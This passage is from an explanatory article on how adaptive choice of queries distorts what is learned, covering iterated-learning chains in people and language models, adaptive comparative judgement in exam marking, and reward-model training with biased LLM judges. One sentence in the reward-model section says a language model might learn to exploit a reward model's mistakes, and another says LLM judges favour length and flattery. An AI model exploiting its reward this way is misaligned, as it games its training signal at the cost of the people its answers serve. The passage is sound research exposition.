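Now consider learners who maximize. If the object is one on which the languages agree, it provides no evidence, so they choose language 1. Otherwise they believe what they see. A speaker of language 2 is therefore followed by a speaker of language 1 with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 52.5\%$. The opposite switch requires both an informative object and a mistake, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.05 = 2.5\%$. The long-run share of language 1 is

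$$\frac{52.5}{52.5+2.5} \approx 95\%.$$

The share of learners speaking language 1 would be 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%. Even if every learner considered language 1 only slightly more likely, nearly all of them would speak it. Someone who took the 95% as a measure of the learners' beliefs would be wrong about those beliefs as well as about the world.

### An experiment with 32 families

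An experiment with 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether people behave like this. Each student saw horizontal bars of various widths and learned the height of the vertical bar that went with each. The student then predicted heights for 50 widths without feedback, and those predictions became the training data for the next student. There were 32 "families" of nine students, and the first student in each learned one of four relationships: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

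Earlier research suggested that people expect rising lines, and 28 of the 32 families ended with one, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. Three families ended with a falling line, and one hadn't settled. Nine generations are too few to measure the prior precisely, but the general shift toward rising lines fits the theorem.

All eight families that started with the falling line reproduced it for at least one generation, so people could learn it. Most of these families then lost it because later students learned from the previous student's answers, including the mistakes, and never saw the original data. Feeding the answers back therefore did damage here, unlike in the doctor's case.

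### Adding data from the world

We can use the two-language example to separate the harm done by the chain from the harm done by the prior. Suppose language 2 is correct, and some learners get their single observation from a native speaker of it, who also makes mistakes 5% of the time. The table gives the long-run share of learners who wrongly choose language 1.

| Source of each learner's observation | Learners who sample | Learners who maximize |
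|---|---|---|
| Always the previous learner | 60% | 95% |
| Previous learner or native speaker, with equal chance | 45% | 68% |
| Always a native speaker | 36% | 53% |

The bottom row has no chain, so its errors come from combining a misleading prior with a single observation. The chain adds 24 percentage points of error for samplers and about 42 for maximizers, measured as the difference between the top and bottom rows. Fresh data remove the error the chain adds, but each learner needs more data to remove the error in the bottom row.

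Evidence works much better if every learner sees it and keeps it. Suppose that, besides the previous learner's example, everyone sees the same two observations from native speakers, each 19 times as likely under language 2 as under language 1. Together they turn the prior odds of 1.5 to 1 for language 1 into odds of about 240 to 1 for language 2, which act as a new prior for the whole chain. Samplers then choose language 1 only 0.4% of the time, and maximizers eventually stop choosing it. Griffiths and Kalish describe the general case for maximizers, in which lasting outside evidence centers the chain on the peak of the posterior instead of the peak of the prior. Fresh data matter for the same reason when a developer retrains a model on its own outputs.

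### Language models in the chain

Researchers have also used these methods to find out what language models expect. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) had GPT-4 repeatedly fill in a missing number in a color code for a named object. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) ran 100 iterated-learning chains with GPT-4. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the data in the prompt changed from step to step.

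In one task, the prompt gives the number of heads in some coin flips, and the model predicts the number in 100 more. A program then simulates flips of a coin that lands heads at the predicted rate and puts the result into the next prompt. Repeating this produced chains of predictions that ended near 0% or 100% heads, consistent with a prior belief that every coin is completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025) offer another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and simply repeats the share of heads it sees. Given 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten simulated flips might contain 8 heads, or 6, and the model then repeats that share. The number of heads varies at random until it reaches 0 or 10, and then it can't change. The share of heads stays the same on average, so a chain that starts at 7 out of 10 ends at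 all heads with probability 70% and at all tails with probability 30%. These two endpoints are traps of the kind that the theorem rules out. The final result depends on chance and the procedure, and reflects neither the world nor any belief of the model.

Their test is to start chains from different points, since a chain that samples a prior should reach the same distribution wherever it starts. They tried this on six models from 2024. On the coin task, the results for GPT-4o mini depended on the starting point and matched the formula for a model that just repeats the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave the same distribution from every start, centered on a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads. That result would pass the test without showing that GPT-4o's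 prior favors heads. When predicting how long a person would live, all six models gave consistent results from different starting points.

Even if the judge samples properly, the chain can converge to the wrong prior when the program doesn't generate examples the way the judge thinks it does. *PriorProbe* (2026), a paper on people's expectations about facial expressions, raises this problem for iterated learning in general.

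*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) estimates a model's prior from a fixed set of prompts instead of a chain. The researchers gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet someone had shifted each letter to encode a message. There was no message, so every shift was equally plausible, but the models clearly favored some shifts over others. Because no answer affects a later prompt, the estimate can't get stuck the way a chain can. However, the method needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, and the researchers must know how strongly each prompt supports each answer.

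## Pairing exam scripts by their earlier results

An exam board wants to know how good each pupil's work is, whereas the psychologists in the previous section wanted to know what their judges believed. The board rarely has known-answer queries for checking its judges, so it relies on their agreement. If many judges, each reading different pairs of exam scripts, produce a consistent ranking, the board treats it as sound. But when earlier results determine the pairs, judges can appear to agree even if they are guessing.

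### How the pairing works

In *comparative judgement*, teachers or examiners read two pupils' scripts and say which is better, and a computer fits the Bradley-Terry model to their decisions. *Adaptive comparative judgement* also uses the decisions so far to choose the next pairs. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) describes how a research project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the method to assess portfolios of school design work.

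In the project's main trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios. The software chose the first pairs at random. For the next three rounds it used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with the same number of wins. From then on, it estimated every portfolio's strength after each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the stronger portfolio should win two times out of three. Such a pair gives about 90% as much information as an even match, and the judges found the choice manageable. The trial ended after 17 rounds and 3,416 comparisons, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs.

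### What the reliability figure measures

The usual measure of success is *scale separation reliability*. Let $V$ be the variance of the estimated strengths and $E$ the average of their squared standard errors. Then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V-E}{V}.$$

Reliability is meant to be the share of the variation between scripts that reflects real differences rather than error. In the portfolio trial, the strengths had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, so the reliability was about $(9-0.45)/9$, or 0.95, which is very high for a school exam.

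With random pairs, a high reliability is evidence that the judges agree. If they flipped coins, each script would win about half its comparisons and the estimated strengths would differ only by chance, so $V$ would be about as large as $E$ and the reliability would be close to zero. For $V$ to be much larger than $E$, the same scripts must win consistently across different judges. *Scale Separation Reliability*, a 2018 analysis of 26 sets of non-adaptive comparisons, found that the reliability is a good estimate of how well the rankings from two halves of the judges correlate. The results were mixed on whether it also measures correlation with the truth.

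### Agreement from coin flips

Now suppose 16 scripts are equally good, the judges choose each winner by flipping a coin, and the software pairs scripts with equal wins. Eight scripts win in the first round. After the second round, four scripts have two wins, eight have one and four have none. After the fourth round, one script has four wins, four have three, six have two, four have one and one has none, however the coins land.

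Random pairing would produce the same spread of wins on average, but pairing scripts by their earlier results changes whom the winners have beaten. The script with four wins beat an opponent that had already won once in round two, one that had won twice in round three and one that had won three times in round four. Its four opponents won, on average, 75% of their other comparisons, compared with 50% under random pairing.

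The Bradley-Terry model treats these opponents as strong. It chooses the strengths so that each script's number of wins equals the sum of its estimated chances of winning:

$$w_A = \sum_{\text{opponents } B} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If a script wins three comparisons out of four, its four chances of winning must add up to three. Against opponents of strength 0, each chance is 75%, which puts the script's strength at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the opponents have a strength of 1.10, perhaps because they also won three out of four against average scripts, the same record puts it at 2.20. In the same way, a script that loses most of its comparisons gets a lower strength if its opponents also lost most of theirs. The top and bottom of the scale therefore move apart, although all the scripts are equally good.

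The standard errors don't correct for this because the usual formula treats the pairs as fixed in advance. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the estimates depend only on which script beat which, so a given set of results produces the same scale under either pairing rule. But adaptive pairing makes strong-looking scripts more likely to beat other strong-looking scripts, and those results stretch the scale. So $V$ grows by more than $E$, and the reliability rises.

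The effect can be large. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliabilities above 0.8. An exam board would take such a figure to mean that at least 80% of the variation reflected real differences in quality, when none of it did.

Alastair Pollitt, the method's leading advocate, objected that the simulations were unrealistic. His own simulations used a much wider range of quality, based on earlier adaptive studies. But his argument was circular, because the critics claimed that adaptive pairing had exaggerated the range in those studies. Settling the matter required real scripts and judges.

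### The same essays, paired in two ways

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) collected three sets of judgements on English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at 16. In the first, 18 experienced examiners compared 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. In the second, the same group compared nearly every possible pair from 20 of those essays, so results could not influence the pairing. In the third, 16 different examiners compared all 150 essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay.

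The reported reliability was 0.97 in the adaptive study, 0.82 in the full cross-comparison of the 20 essays, and 0.70 in the study with random pairs. (The final version of the study revised the last two figures to 0.84 and 0.72.) The error share is one minus the reliability, so the adaptive study's figure implies that 3% of the variation was error, compared with 18% in the cross-comparison.

The stretched scale also shows in the essays' strengths, which had a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive study and 1.77 in the random one. It was 1.52 when the researchers combined all the data, which gave them about 31 comparisons per essay. An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99% of the time according to the adaptive scale, but 82% of the time according to the combined data.

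### False confidence and wrong rankings

A stretched scale can still put the essays in the right order. If the software doubled every essay's strength, the ranking would stay the same and only the confidence in it would be wrong. So we need to check separately whether adaptive pairing gave a worse ranking.

Vitello and Bramley compared both scales with the marks the Principal Examiner, who was in charge of marking the paper, gave each essay and another by the same pupil. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with both sets of marks. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, checked the same essays against the pupils' results in other parts of their English exams.

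| Rank correlation with | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English coursework (128 pupils) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Whole English literature exam (121 pupils) | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Random error weakens correlations, so a scale's correlation with another measure is roughly proportional to the square root of the scale's reliability. If both scales measured the same thing and their reliabilities were 0.97 and 0.72, the adaptive correlations should have been about 16% higher than the random ones, or 0.66 and 0.71, but they were lower. Benton and Gallacher conclude that such a large improvement in reliability isn't credible if prediction doesn't improve.

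With so few pupils, however, the small advantage of random pairs could be due to chance. The random comparisons were also made by different examiners, who may have been slightly better judges. The study comes close to the test of rerunning a procedure with random queries. It shows that adaptive pairing produced false confidence, but not that it produced a worse ranking.

A ranking can still be poor when its reliability figure is high. Kimbell describes a test in which two panels used the adaptive software to rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The reliability was 0.95, so the two rankings should have correlated at about that level, but they correlated at only 0.64. Some of the difference may reflect real disagreement between the panels about what makes a good essay, which a board would also want to know about. The same software did much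 better in two studies of mathematics, where the reliability was around 0.9 and the rankings from separate panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. A high figure can therefore be roughly right when judges agree, but a board can't tell from the figure alone whether they do.

In the extreme case of the coin-flipping judges, the ranking is worthless under either pairing rule. The board would notice the problem from the low reliability if the pairs were random, but might miss it if they were adaptive.

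### Pairing scripts less closely

The Baccalaureate result and Bramley's criticism led the software's developers to investigate. As Kimbell recounts, Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018) simulated 100 scripts over 40 rounds, varying the spread of quality and how closely the software matched the scripts. The reliability estimates were too high in the first ten or so rounds under every setting, most of all when the scripts were closely matched and the judges could not distinguish them well. Random pairing inflated the estimates less. But when judges could distinguish the scripts very well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability up to ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

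They proposed raising the minimum gap in estimated strength between paired scripts from 0.67 to between 1.5 and 2.5, and not trusting the reliability figure before round 15 (for a gap of 1.5) or round 12 (for a gap of 2.5). The company that now owns the software has adopted this proposal. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds should then remove the inflation, but he also asked whether adaptivity is worth it.

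Suppose true strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9, the value Bramley considers realistic. Two scripts 1.5 apart score 0.149 on the $p(1-p)$ measure of information, while a random pair scores about 0.124 on average. The modified rule therefore yields at most about 20% more information per comparison than random pairing. A gap of 2.5 scores only 0.070, which is worse than choosing at random.

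If the standard deviation is 6.6, the value that Rangel-Smith and Lynch used for expert judges, most random pairs are very uneven and score about 0.042 on average. A pair with a gap of 1.5 is then about three and a half times as informative as the average random pair. Adaptive pairing helps most when the scripts differ so much that judges rarely disagree. But a wide spread on an adaptive scale is weak evidence that the scripts differ that much, because the pairing may have produced the spread.

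### Correcting the scale afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn keep the adaptive pairs but change the analysis. The Bradley-Terry model needs a correction however the pairs are chosen, because otherwise a script that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength. The usual correction, a *penalty*, moves each script's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons, so 12 wins out of 15 count as 11.82.

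The penalty works for random pairs, where strong scripts win most of the time. In an adaptive assessment, a strong script is paired with other strong scripts and may win only 8 out of 15 comparisons. The penalty then subtracts only 0.02 wins, even though the script's estimated strength may be extreme.

Hamilton and Tawn prefer a penalty based on a script's estimated chance of beating each of the other scripts, including those it never met. If that chance averages 95%, the penalty subtracts 0.27 wins. The penalty acts like adding a few tenths of a win and an equal fraction of a loss to each script's real results, spread evenly over all the other scripts. These imaginary results connect the top of the scale directly to the bottom.

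They tested both penalties in simulated assessments of 100 scripts with 20 comparisons each. Both worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairing, the usual penalty left the spread clearly exaggerated, while the all-scripts penalty gave about the right spread overall. They then reanalyzed the GCSE essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated strengths, and the number after the all-scripts penalty is the setting that controls the penalty's size.

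| Analysis | Adaptive study | Random study | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Usual penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| All-scripts penalty, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| All-scripts penalty, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

So most of the exaggeration goes away without any new judgements. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. A penalty of 0.5 brings the spread of the adaptive essays into line with the combined data, but it seems to shrink the random study's scale too much. A board with only an adaptive study would have no combined data to guide the choice.

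Their other remedy, a *bootstrap*, measures the exaggeration directly. The analyst estimates the strengths, treats them as true, and simulates the whole assessment many times, including the rule that picks the pairs. If a script's first estimate is 3 and the simulations return 4 on average, the procedure has added 1, so the analyst subtracts 1 from the first estimate and reports 2. In the Swiss simulations this reduced the bias almost to zero, whichever penalty the analyst started with. However, the analyst must know the exact pairing rule, which Hamilton and Tawn couldn't obtain for the GCSE essays, so they have not shown that the bootstrap works on real judgements.

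More comparisons would also reduce the exaggeration, so it isn't lock-in. If two equally good scripts near the top of the scale are compared repeatedly, each will win about half the time and their estimates will move closer together. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that under adaptive pairing the estimates converge to the true strengths if every pair keeps receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons. A pairing rule can ensure this by choosing a random pair every so often. But exam boards stop after 15 or 20 comparisons per script, and they often use the reliability figure to decide how many they need. An inflated figure can therefore lead them to stop before further comparisons have corrected it.

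### Comparing two groups of judges

A more direct check on agreement is whether different judges produce the same ranking. To calculate *split-halves reliability*, the analyst divides the judges at random into two groups, fits the model to each group's decisions, and correlates the two sets of strengths. They repeat this, often 100 times, and take the average or median correlation.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated both kinds of reliability for 101 sets of judgements and found a median of 0.91 for scale separation reliability and 0.79 for split-halves reliability. Much of that difference is because each half has only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction for this, raises 0.79 to $2 \times 0.79/1.79$, or 0.88.

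The 19 adaptive assessments in the collection had an average scale separation reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for 32 non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons per script. The assessments also differed in subject and in who the judges were, so this is weaker evidence than the GCSE study, but it supports the same conclusion.

For non-adaptive assessments, Kinnear and colleagues consider scale separation reliability an adequate stand-in for agreement between judges if boards require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They recommend about 20 comparisons per script. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41, based on simulations with random pairs. It adds that the reliability figure may also be too high when judges apply different standards or when the scripts differ little in quality.

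Splitting the judges into two groups after an adaptive assessment can overstate their agreement, because both groups' decisions helped to choose the pairs. Suppose a script does well by luck with the first group. The software then matches it with other successful scripts, some of which did well because of the second group's decisions. When the analyst fits the model to the second group's decisions alone, the script gets a higher strength estimate because it faced strong opponents, even if that group preferred it only half the time. The two groups' results can therefore correlate even when the judges are guessing. Two panels that each work through their own sequence of pairs, as in the Baccalaureate test, avoid this problem.

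Even with two separate panels, we can only measure whether judges agree with each other. Benton and Gallacher quote a 1996 study by Pollitt and Murray, in which judges compared videos of people taking an English speaking test. The candidates' personalities, looks, nationalities and cultural backgrounds influenced the judges to some extent. If all the judges share such a preference, both panels will reproduce it and both reliability figures will be high. Random pairing would not prevent this biased consensus. The proof by Jayasinghe and colleagues doesn't rule it out either, since the "true strengths" in the proof are whatever determines the judges' choices. They also simulated unreliable judges by replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips, which did little harm at moderate noise levels. But coin flips don't favour any script, so we can learn little from this test about judges who share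 a bias.

Benton and Gallacher checked for one possible bias in the judging of the GCSE essays, a preference for length. Very short essays got low scores, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. The pattern was much the same for the random comparisons and the Principal Examiner's marks. So the comparisons don't seem to have favoured long essays more than ordinary marking does, but this check can't detect a bias that the Principal Examiner shares.

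## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model

A developer training a language model needs scores for millions of new answers that nobody has read, whereas an exam board only has to rank scripts that its judges have read. To get these scores, the developer uses comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. If the reward model learns the judge's errors, those errors can affect answers to questions unlike any the judge saw.

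### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. A reward model learns from many thousands of such choices.

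To build one, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single score. The rest of the network turns the question and answer into a list of numbers called *features*. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters produces 4,096 of them. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features. If $X(z)$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $z$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, then the Bradley-Terry model becomes

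$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-X(z)\cdot\theta}}.$$

Training finds the weights that best predict the judge's choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model scores all answers with the same weights, so every comparison affects the scores of many other answers. This is why a few thousand comparisons can be useful well beyond the answers compared, and also how a bias on one kind of question can spread to another.

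### Which pairs to ask about

In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, Zhao and Jun (2026) try to use fewer labels by choosing pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the developer is confident that the first answer's reward minus the second's is between 1 and 5 in one pair and between −0.2 and 0.4 in another. The first range is much wider, but the first answer wins throughout it, so the next query should go to the second pair. Zhao and Jun prove that one version of their method finds the preferred answer in every pair with close to the smallest possible number of labels. The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the fitted model.

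A pair can look even because the developer knows little about it or because the two answers are equally good. If several reward models fit the data so far, and half give answer A a 90% chance of winning while half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the judge's choice would be strong evidence for one half. If they all say 50%, the average is the same, but the choice reveals nothing about which model is right. A rule called *expected information gain* measures this difference. It takes the uncertainty about the judge's choice and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The first pair scores 0.53 bits and the second 0. A rule that selects pairs only for being even would score them the same.

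*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested rules for choosing comparisons on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, using five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty. Expected information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. The simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a rule can do worse than random selection even when the judge has no bias.

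When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted the choices well. They attribute this to differences between people, since their method assumes that all the labels reflect one person's preferences.

### When the reward model is too simple

Suppose an extra paragraph improves a short answer but makes no difference to one that is already long. People choose the longer answer 73% of the time when both are short and 50% of the time when both are long. A reward model with a single weight for length has to make the same prediction for both kinds of pair, and the best it can do is the average. If half of the pairs are short, this is

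$$0.5 \times 73\% + 0.5 \times 50\% \approx 62\%.$$

If a selection rule draws 80% of its pairs from the long answers, the average falls to about 55%, and the weight falls from 0.47 to 0.19. More queries in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.19 more precise. The judge answers honestly in both cases, so the whole change comes from the choice of questions. A reward model with separate weights for short and long answers would learn 73% and 50% from either mix.

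Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, call this active learning bias and correct it by giving less weight to the kinds of data that the rule oversampled. In the example, each long pair would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each short pair 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which brings the average back to 62%. Their formula also accounts for drawing items from a fixed pool without repeats. The correction works only if every item has some chance of being selected. If the rule always takes the top-ranked item, the developer can meet this condition by sometimes choosing at random instead.

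Reweighting worked well for linear regression, where a few labels were enough to get close to the ideal line. For neural networks that classify images, performance stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the selected images tend to be hard, which makes a network's error look larger than it is. Networks also overfit, meaning they fit the training data better than new data, which makes the error look smaller. The two distortions partly cancelled, so removing only the first could hurt performance. Reward models are usually large neural networks too, so reweighting may not help them either.

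Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested the problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), using simulated people who accepted or refused gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The software assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, adaptive selection learned their preferences faster than random selection. But when they followed prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more than gains, adaptive selection predicted their choices worse than random selection.

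In general, the further the software's assumptions were from the truth, the more harm adaptive selection did. The harm was smaller when the software assumed that choices were noisier than they really were, but it then learned less from each answer.

Sloman and colleagues also studied linear regression, where the most informative sequence of queries doesn't depend on the answers, so a researcher could choose every query in advance. A wrong model would still converge to a worse fit than it would with random queries. An unrepresentative mix of queries is therefore enough to cause the error, even if earlier answers don't affect which queries are chosen.

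### Judge errors that no longer cancel

Many developers now use language models as judges because they are much cheaper than people. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC-Align* that these judges have biases, including favoring long answers and flattery. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how the selection of comparisons interacts with such biases.

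Their target is the preferences of a stated human population. Let $p^*(z)$ be the probability that a person from this population prefers the first answer in pair $z$, and $q(z)$ the probability that the judge does. The judge's error is

$$\delta(z) = q(z) - p^*(z).$$

Training sets the weights so that, for every feature, the gap between actual and predicted choices, multiplied by the feature difference, averages zero. This is the same kind of condition as in exam marking, where each script's wins must equal its expected wins. At the correct human weights, the average is

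$$b = E[\delta(z)\,X(z)].$$

If $b$ is zero, the judge's errors cancel, and a reward model trained on enough of the judge's answers learns the human weights. Otherwise, it learns different weights.

The average depends on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose the selection rule draws pair $z$ $\omega(z)$ times as often as it occurs in a reference collection. Then

$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{reference}} + E_{\text{reference}}\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big].$$

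For example, suppose the first answer in every pair cites sources and the second doesn't, so $X = 1$. People don't care about citations. The judge picks the answer with citations 60% of the time on medical questions and 40% of the time on cooking questions, so the two kinds of pair contribute +0.1 and −0.1. If they are equally common, then

$$b = 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.$$

The answer with citations wins half the time overall, and the reward model correctly learns to ignore citations. But if the rule draws 80% of its pairs from the medical questions, then

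$$b = 0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = +0.06.$$

The answer with citations now wins 56% of the time, so the weight on citations becomes $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to answers with citations even for recipes, where the judge usually picks the answer without them, and although people don't care about citations. More queries in the same proportions would lock this in.

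Random selection would have given the right result, so the selection rule caused the error, but only because the judge was biased. If the judge picked the answer with citations 60% of the time on both kinds of question, $b$ would be 0.1 for any mix. Selection can also reduce the error. If 80% of the reference pairs were medical, a rule that drew equally from both kinds would reduce $b$ from 0.06 to zero. Farquhar and colleagues' reweighting would undo the effect of selection but leave any bias in the reference collection.

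The errors cancel only because this reward model gives citations the same weight in medical and cooking answers. With a separate weight for each, it would learn the judge's bias on both kinds of question, however the developer chose the pairs. A more flexible reward model is thus less sensitive to the mix of queries but reproduces the judge's preferences more closely.

Developers often check that a judge is calibrated, meaning that when it gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. Du and colleagues note that the check applies only to the mix of pairs tested, and that even for that mix it doesn't guarantee that $b$ is zero.

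In one simulation, the judge favors whichever answer comes first, picking it 60% of the time when people are indifferent. There are three kinds of pair, with feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. When these make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, $b$ is zero. When they are equally common, $b$ is 0.13, so the preference for the first position has become a preference for the feature. Showing the two answers in random order would remove this particular bias.

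### Separating the judge's bias from people's preferences

Du and colleagues estimate the human weights and the judge's bias together. They model the log-odds of the judge's choice as

$$X(z)\cdot\theta + W(z)\cdot a,$$

where $W(z)$ describes the features that might sway the judge and $a$ is how strongly they do. Human choices depend only on the first term.

One of their examples has two kinds of pair. With numbers chosen for simplicity, the judge's log-odds are $4\theta + 2a$ on the first kind and $2\theta - 4a$ on the second. If the judge's choices on the first kind imply log-odds of 0.8, the explanation might be $\theta = 0.2$ and no bias, or $\theta = 0.1$ and a bias of $a = 0.2$. Asking about more pairs of the first kind can't distinguish these explanations. But on the second kind, the first explanation predicts log-odds of 0.4 and the second predicts −0.6, so a few queries there would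 show which is right.

A rule that only looks for information about $\theta$ would never ask about the second kind, because $\theta$ has a larger effect on the first. The new method, *nuisance-adjusted optimal design*, subtracts the information that could equally reflect the judge's bias. With a single weight and a single bias, the usable information about $\theta$ is

$$A - \frac{C^2}{D},$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about $\theta$, $D$ is the information about $a$, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. When matches are about even, a label for a pair of the first kind has $A = 4$, $C = 2$ and $D = 1$, so its usable information is $4 - 4/1 = 0$. If two thirds of the labels are for the first kind and one third for the second, the apparent information per label falls to 3, but 2.78 of it is usable. This is the mix that the new method chooses. If the developer also has one human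 label for every judge label, the paper's formula implies that the ordinary rule's expected loss is about 2.1 times as high.

The method can't work if the judge's bias could affect its answers in the same way as any change in the human weights. The developer can then learn only the sum of the weights and the bias from those answers, as in the two worlds that no query can distinguish, and must rely on the human labels.

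The method adjusts for bias and gives priority to reward errors that would change what the trained language model writes. It uses earlier human and judge data to choose the whole batch of pairs before any new answers arrive. Unlike in a staircase procedure, one odd answer therefore can't influence the next question, but mistakes in the earlier data still affect the choice of pairs.

### A test on Chatbot Arena

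On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Du and colleagues used an archive of 49,635 such comparisons that 17 language models had also judged. They combined five set sizes of human labels, from 32 to 512, with three set sizes of judge labels, from 256 to 1,024, and repeated each of the 15 combinations on 15 random splits of the data.

The main measure was regret, the estimated loss from training a language model with the learned reward instead of a reward fitted to a separate set of human votes. The table gives the averages over all judges, budgets and splits, with regret in thousandths.

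| How the new judge labels were chosen | Regret | Accuracy in predicting human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Apparent information, weighted by effect on behaviour | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Apparent information about all weights | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Usable information, weighted by effect on behaviour | 1.99 | 58.3% |

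The new method's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matching rule that ignores overlap with the judge's bias. It was lower in 14 of the 15 splits and for 15 of the 17 judges. The gains tended to be larger for judges whose bias was harder to separate from human preferences, and they shrank as the number of judge labels grew.

Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes was worse than collecting no new labels. This rule probably picked many pairs whose answers hardly differed in the features the reward model used, and such pairs reveal little about the weights.

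All the selection rules in the table used the same correction for judge bias afterwards, so the test can't show how much harm selection does when a developer doesn't model the bias. Accuracy barely changed, and the new method's accuracy advantage over random selection could be due to chance. Du and colleagues point out that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, whereas regret also reflects the size of the reward differences.

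A bigger limitation is that the budgets exclude the 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels that the researchers used to learn the judge's bias. They also used the same human votes to build the reward model they measured regret against. A developer with that many human labels could train on them directly, so the test is better evidence of which selection rule is best than of how much human work the method would save. The method might save more work if a developer could reuse one model of the judge's bias for many later batches. The judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

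### When the model of the bias is wrong

Du and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens when the developer has too little past data to learn the bias well. Each run had 960 new judge labels and 960 new human labels. The table shows the new method's loss minus the matching rule's, with both losses multiplied by the number of judge labels. Positive numbers mean the new method did worse.

| Past human–judge comparisons | Difference in loss |
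|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

When the researchers gave both methods the correct description of the bias, the new method's loss was 0.44 and the other method's was 1.16. With 240 past comparisons, the harm was about twice as large as this possible benefit. The new method uses its model of the bias to decide which pairs are informative, so when that model is wrong, it can favour pairs on which the judge's bias is mistaken for human preference.

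Leaving the bias out was far worse in another simulation, with 3,840 judge labels. The judge again picked the first answer 60% of the time when people were indifferent. The loss was 0.70 with the correct model of the bias and 27.6 with no model of it. Yet when the formula for choosing pairs ignored the bias, it predicted a loss of only 0.39, the lowest of any version. Ignoring the bias therefore made the worst version look the best, as with the inflated reliability figures in exam marking.

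At the other extreme, the researchers allowed a separate bias for each of the six kinds of pair. This made the judge's labels useless, and the loss rose to 4.0. So in this simulation, a developer would have done better to discard the judge's labels than to treat them as unbiased.

### Using human labels as a check

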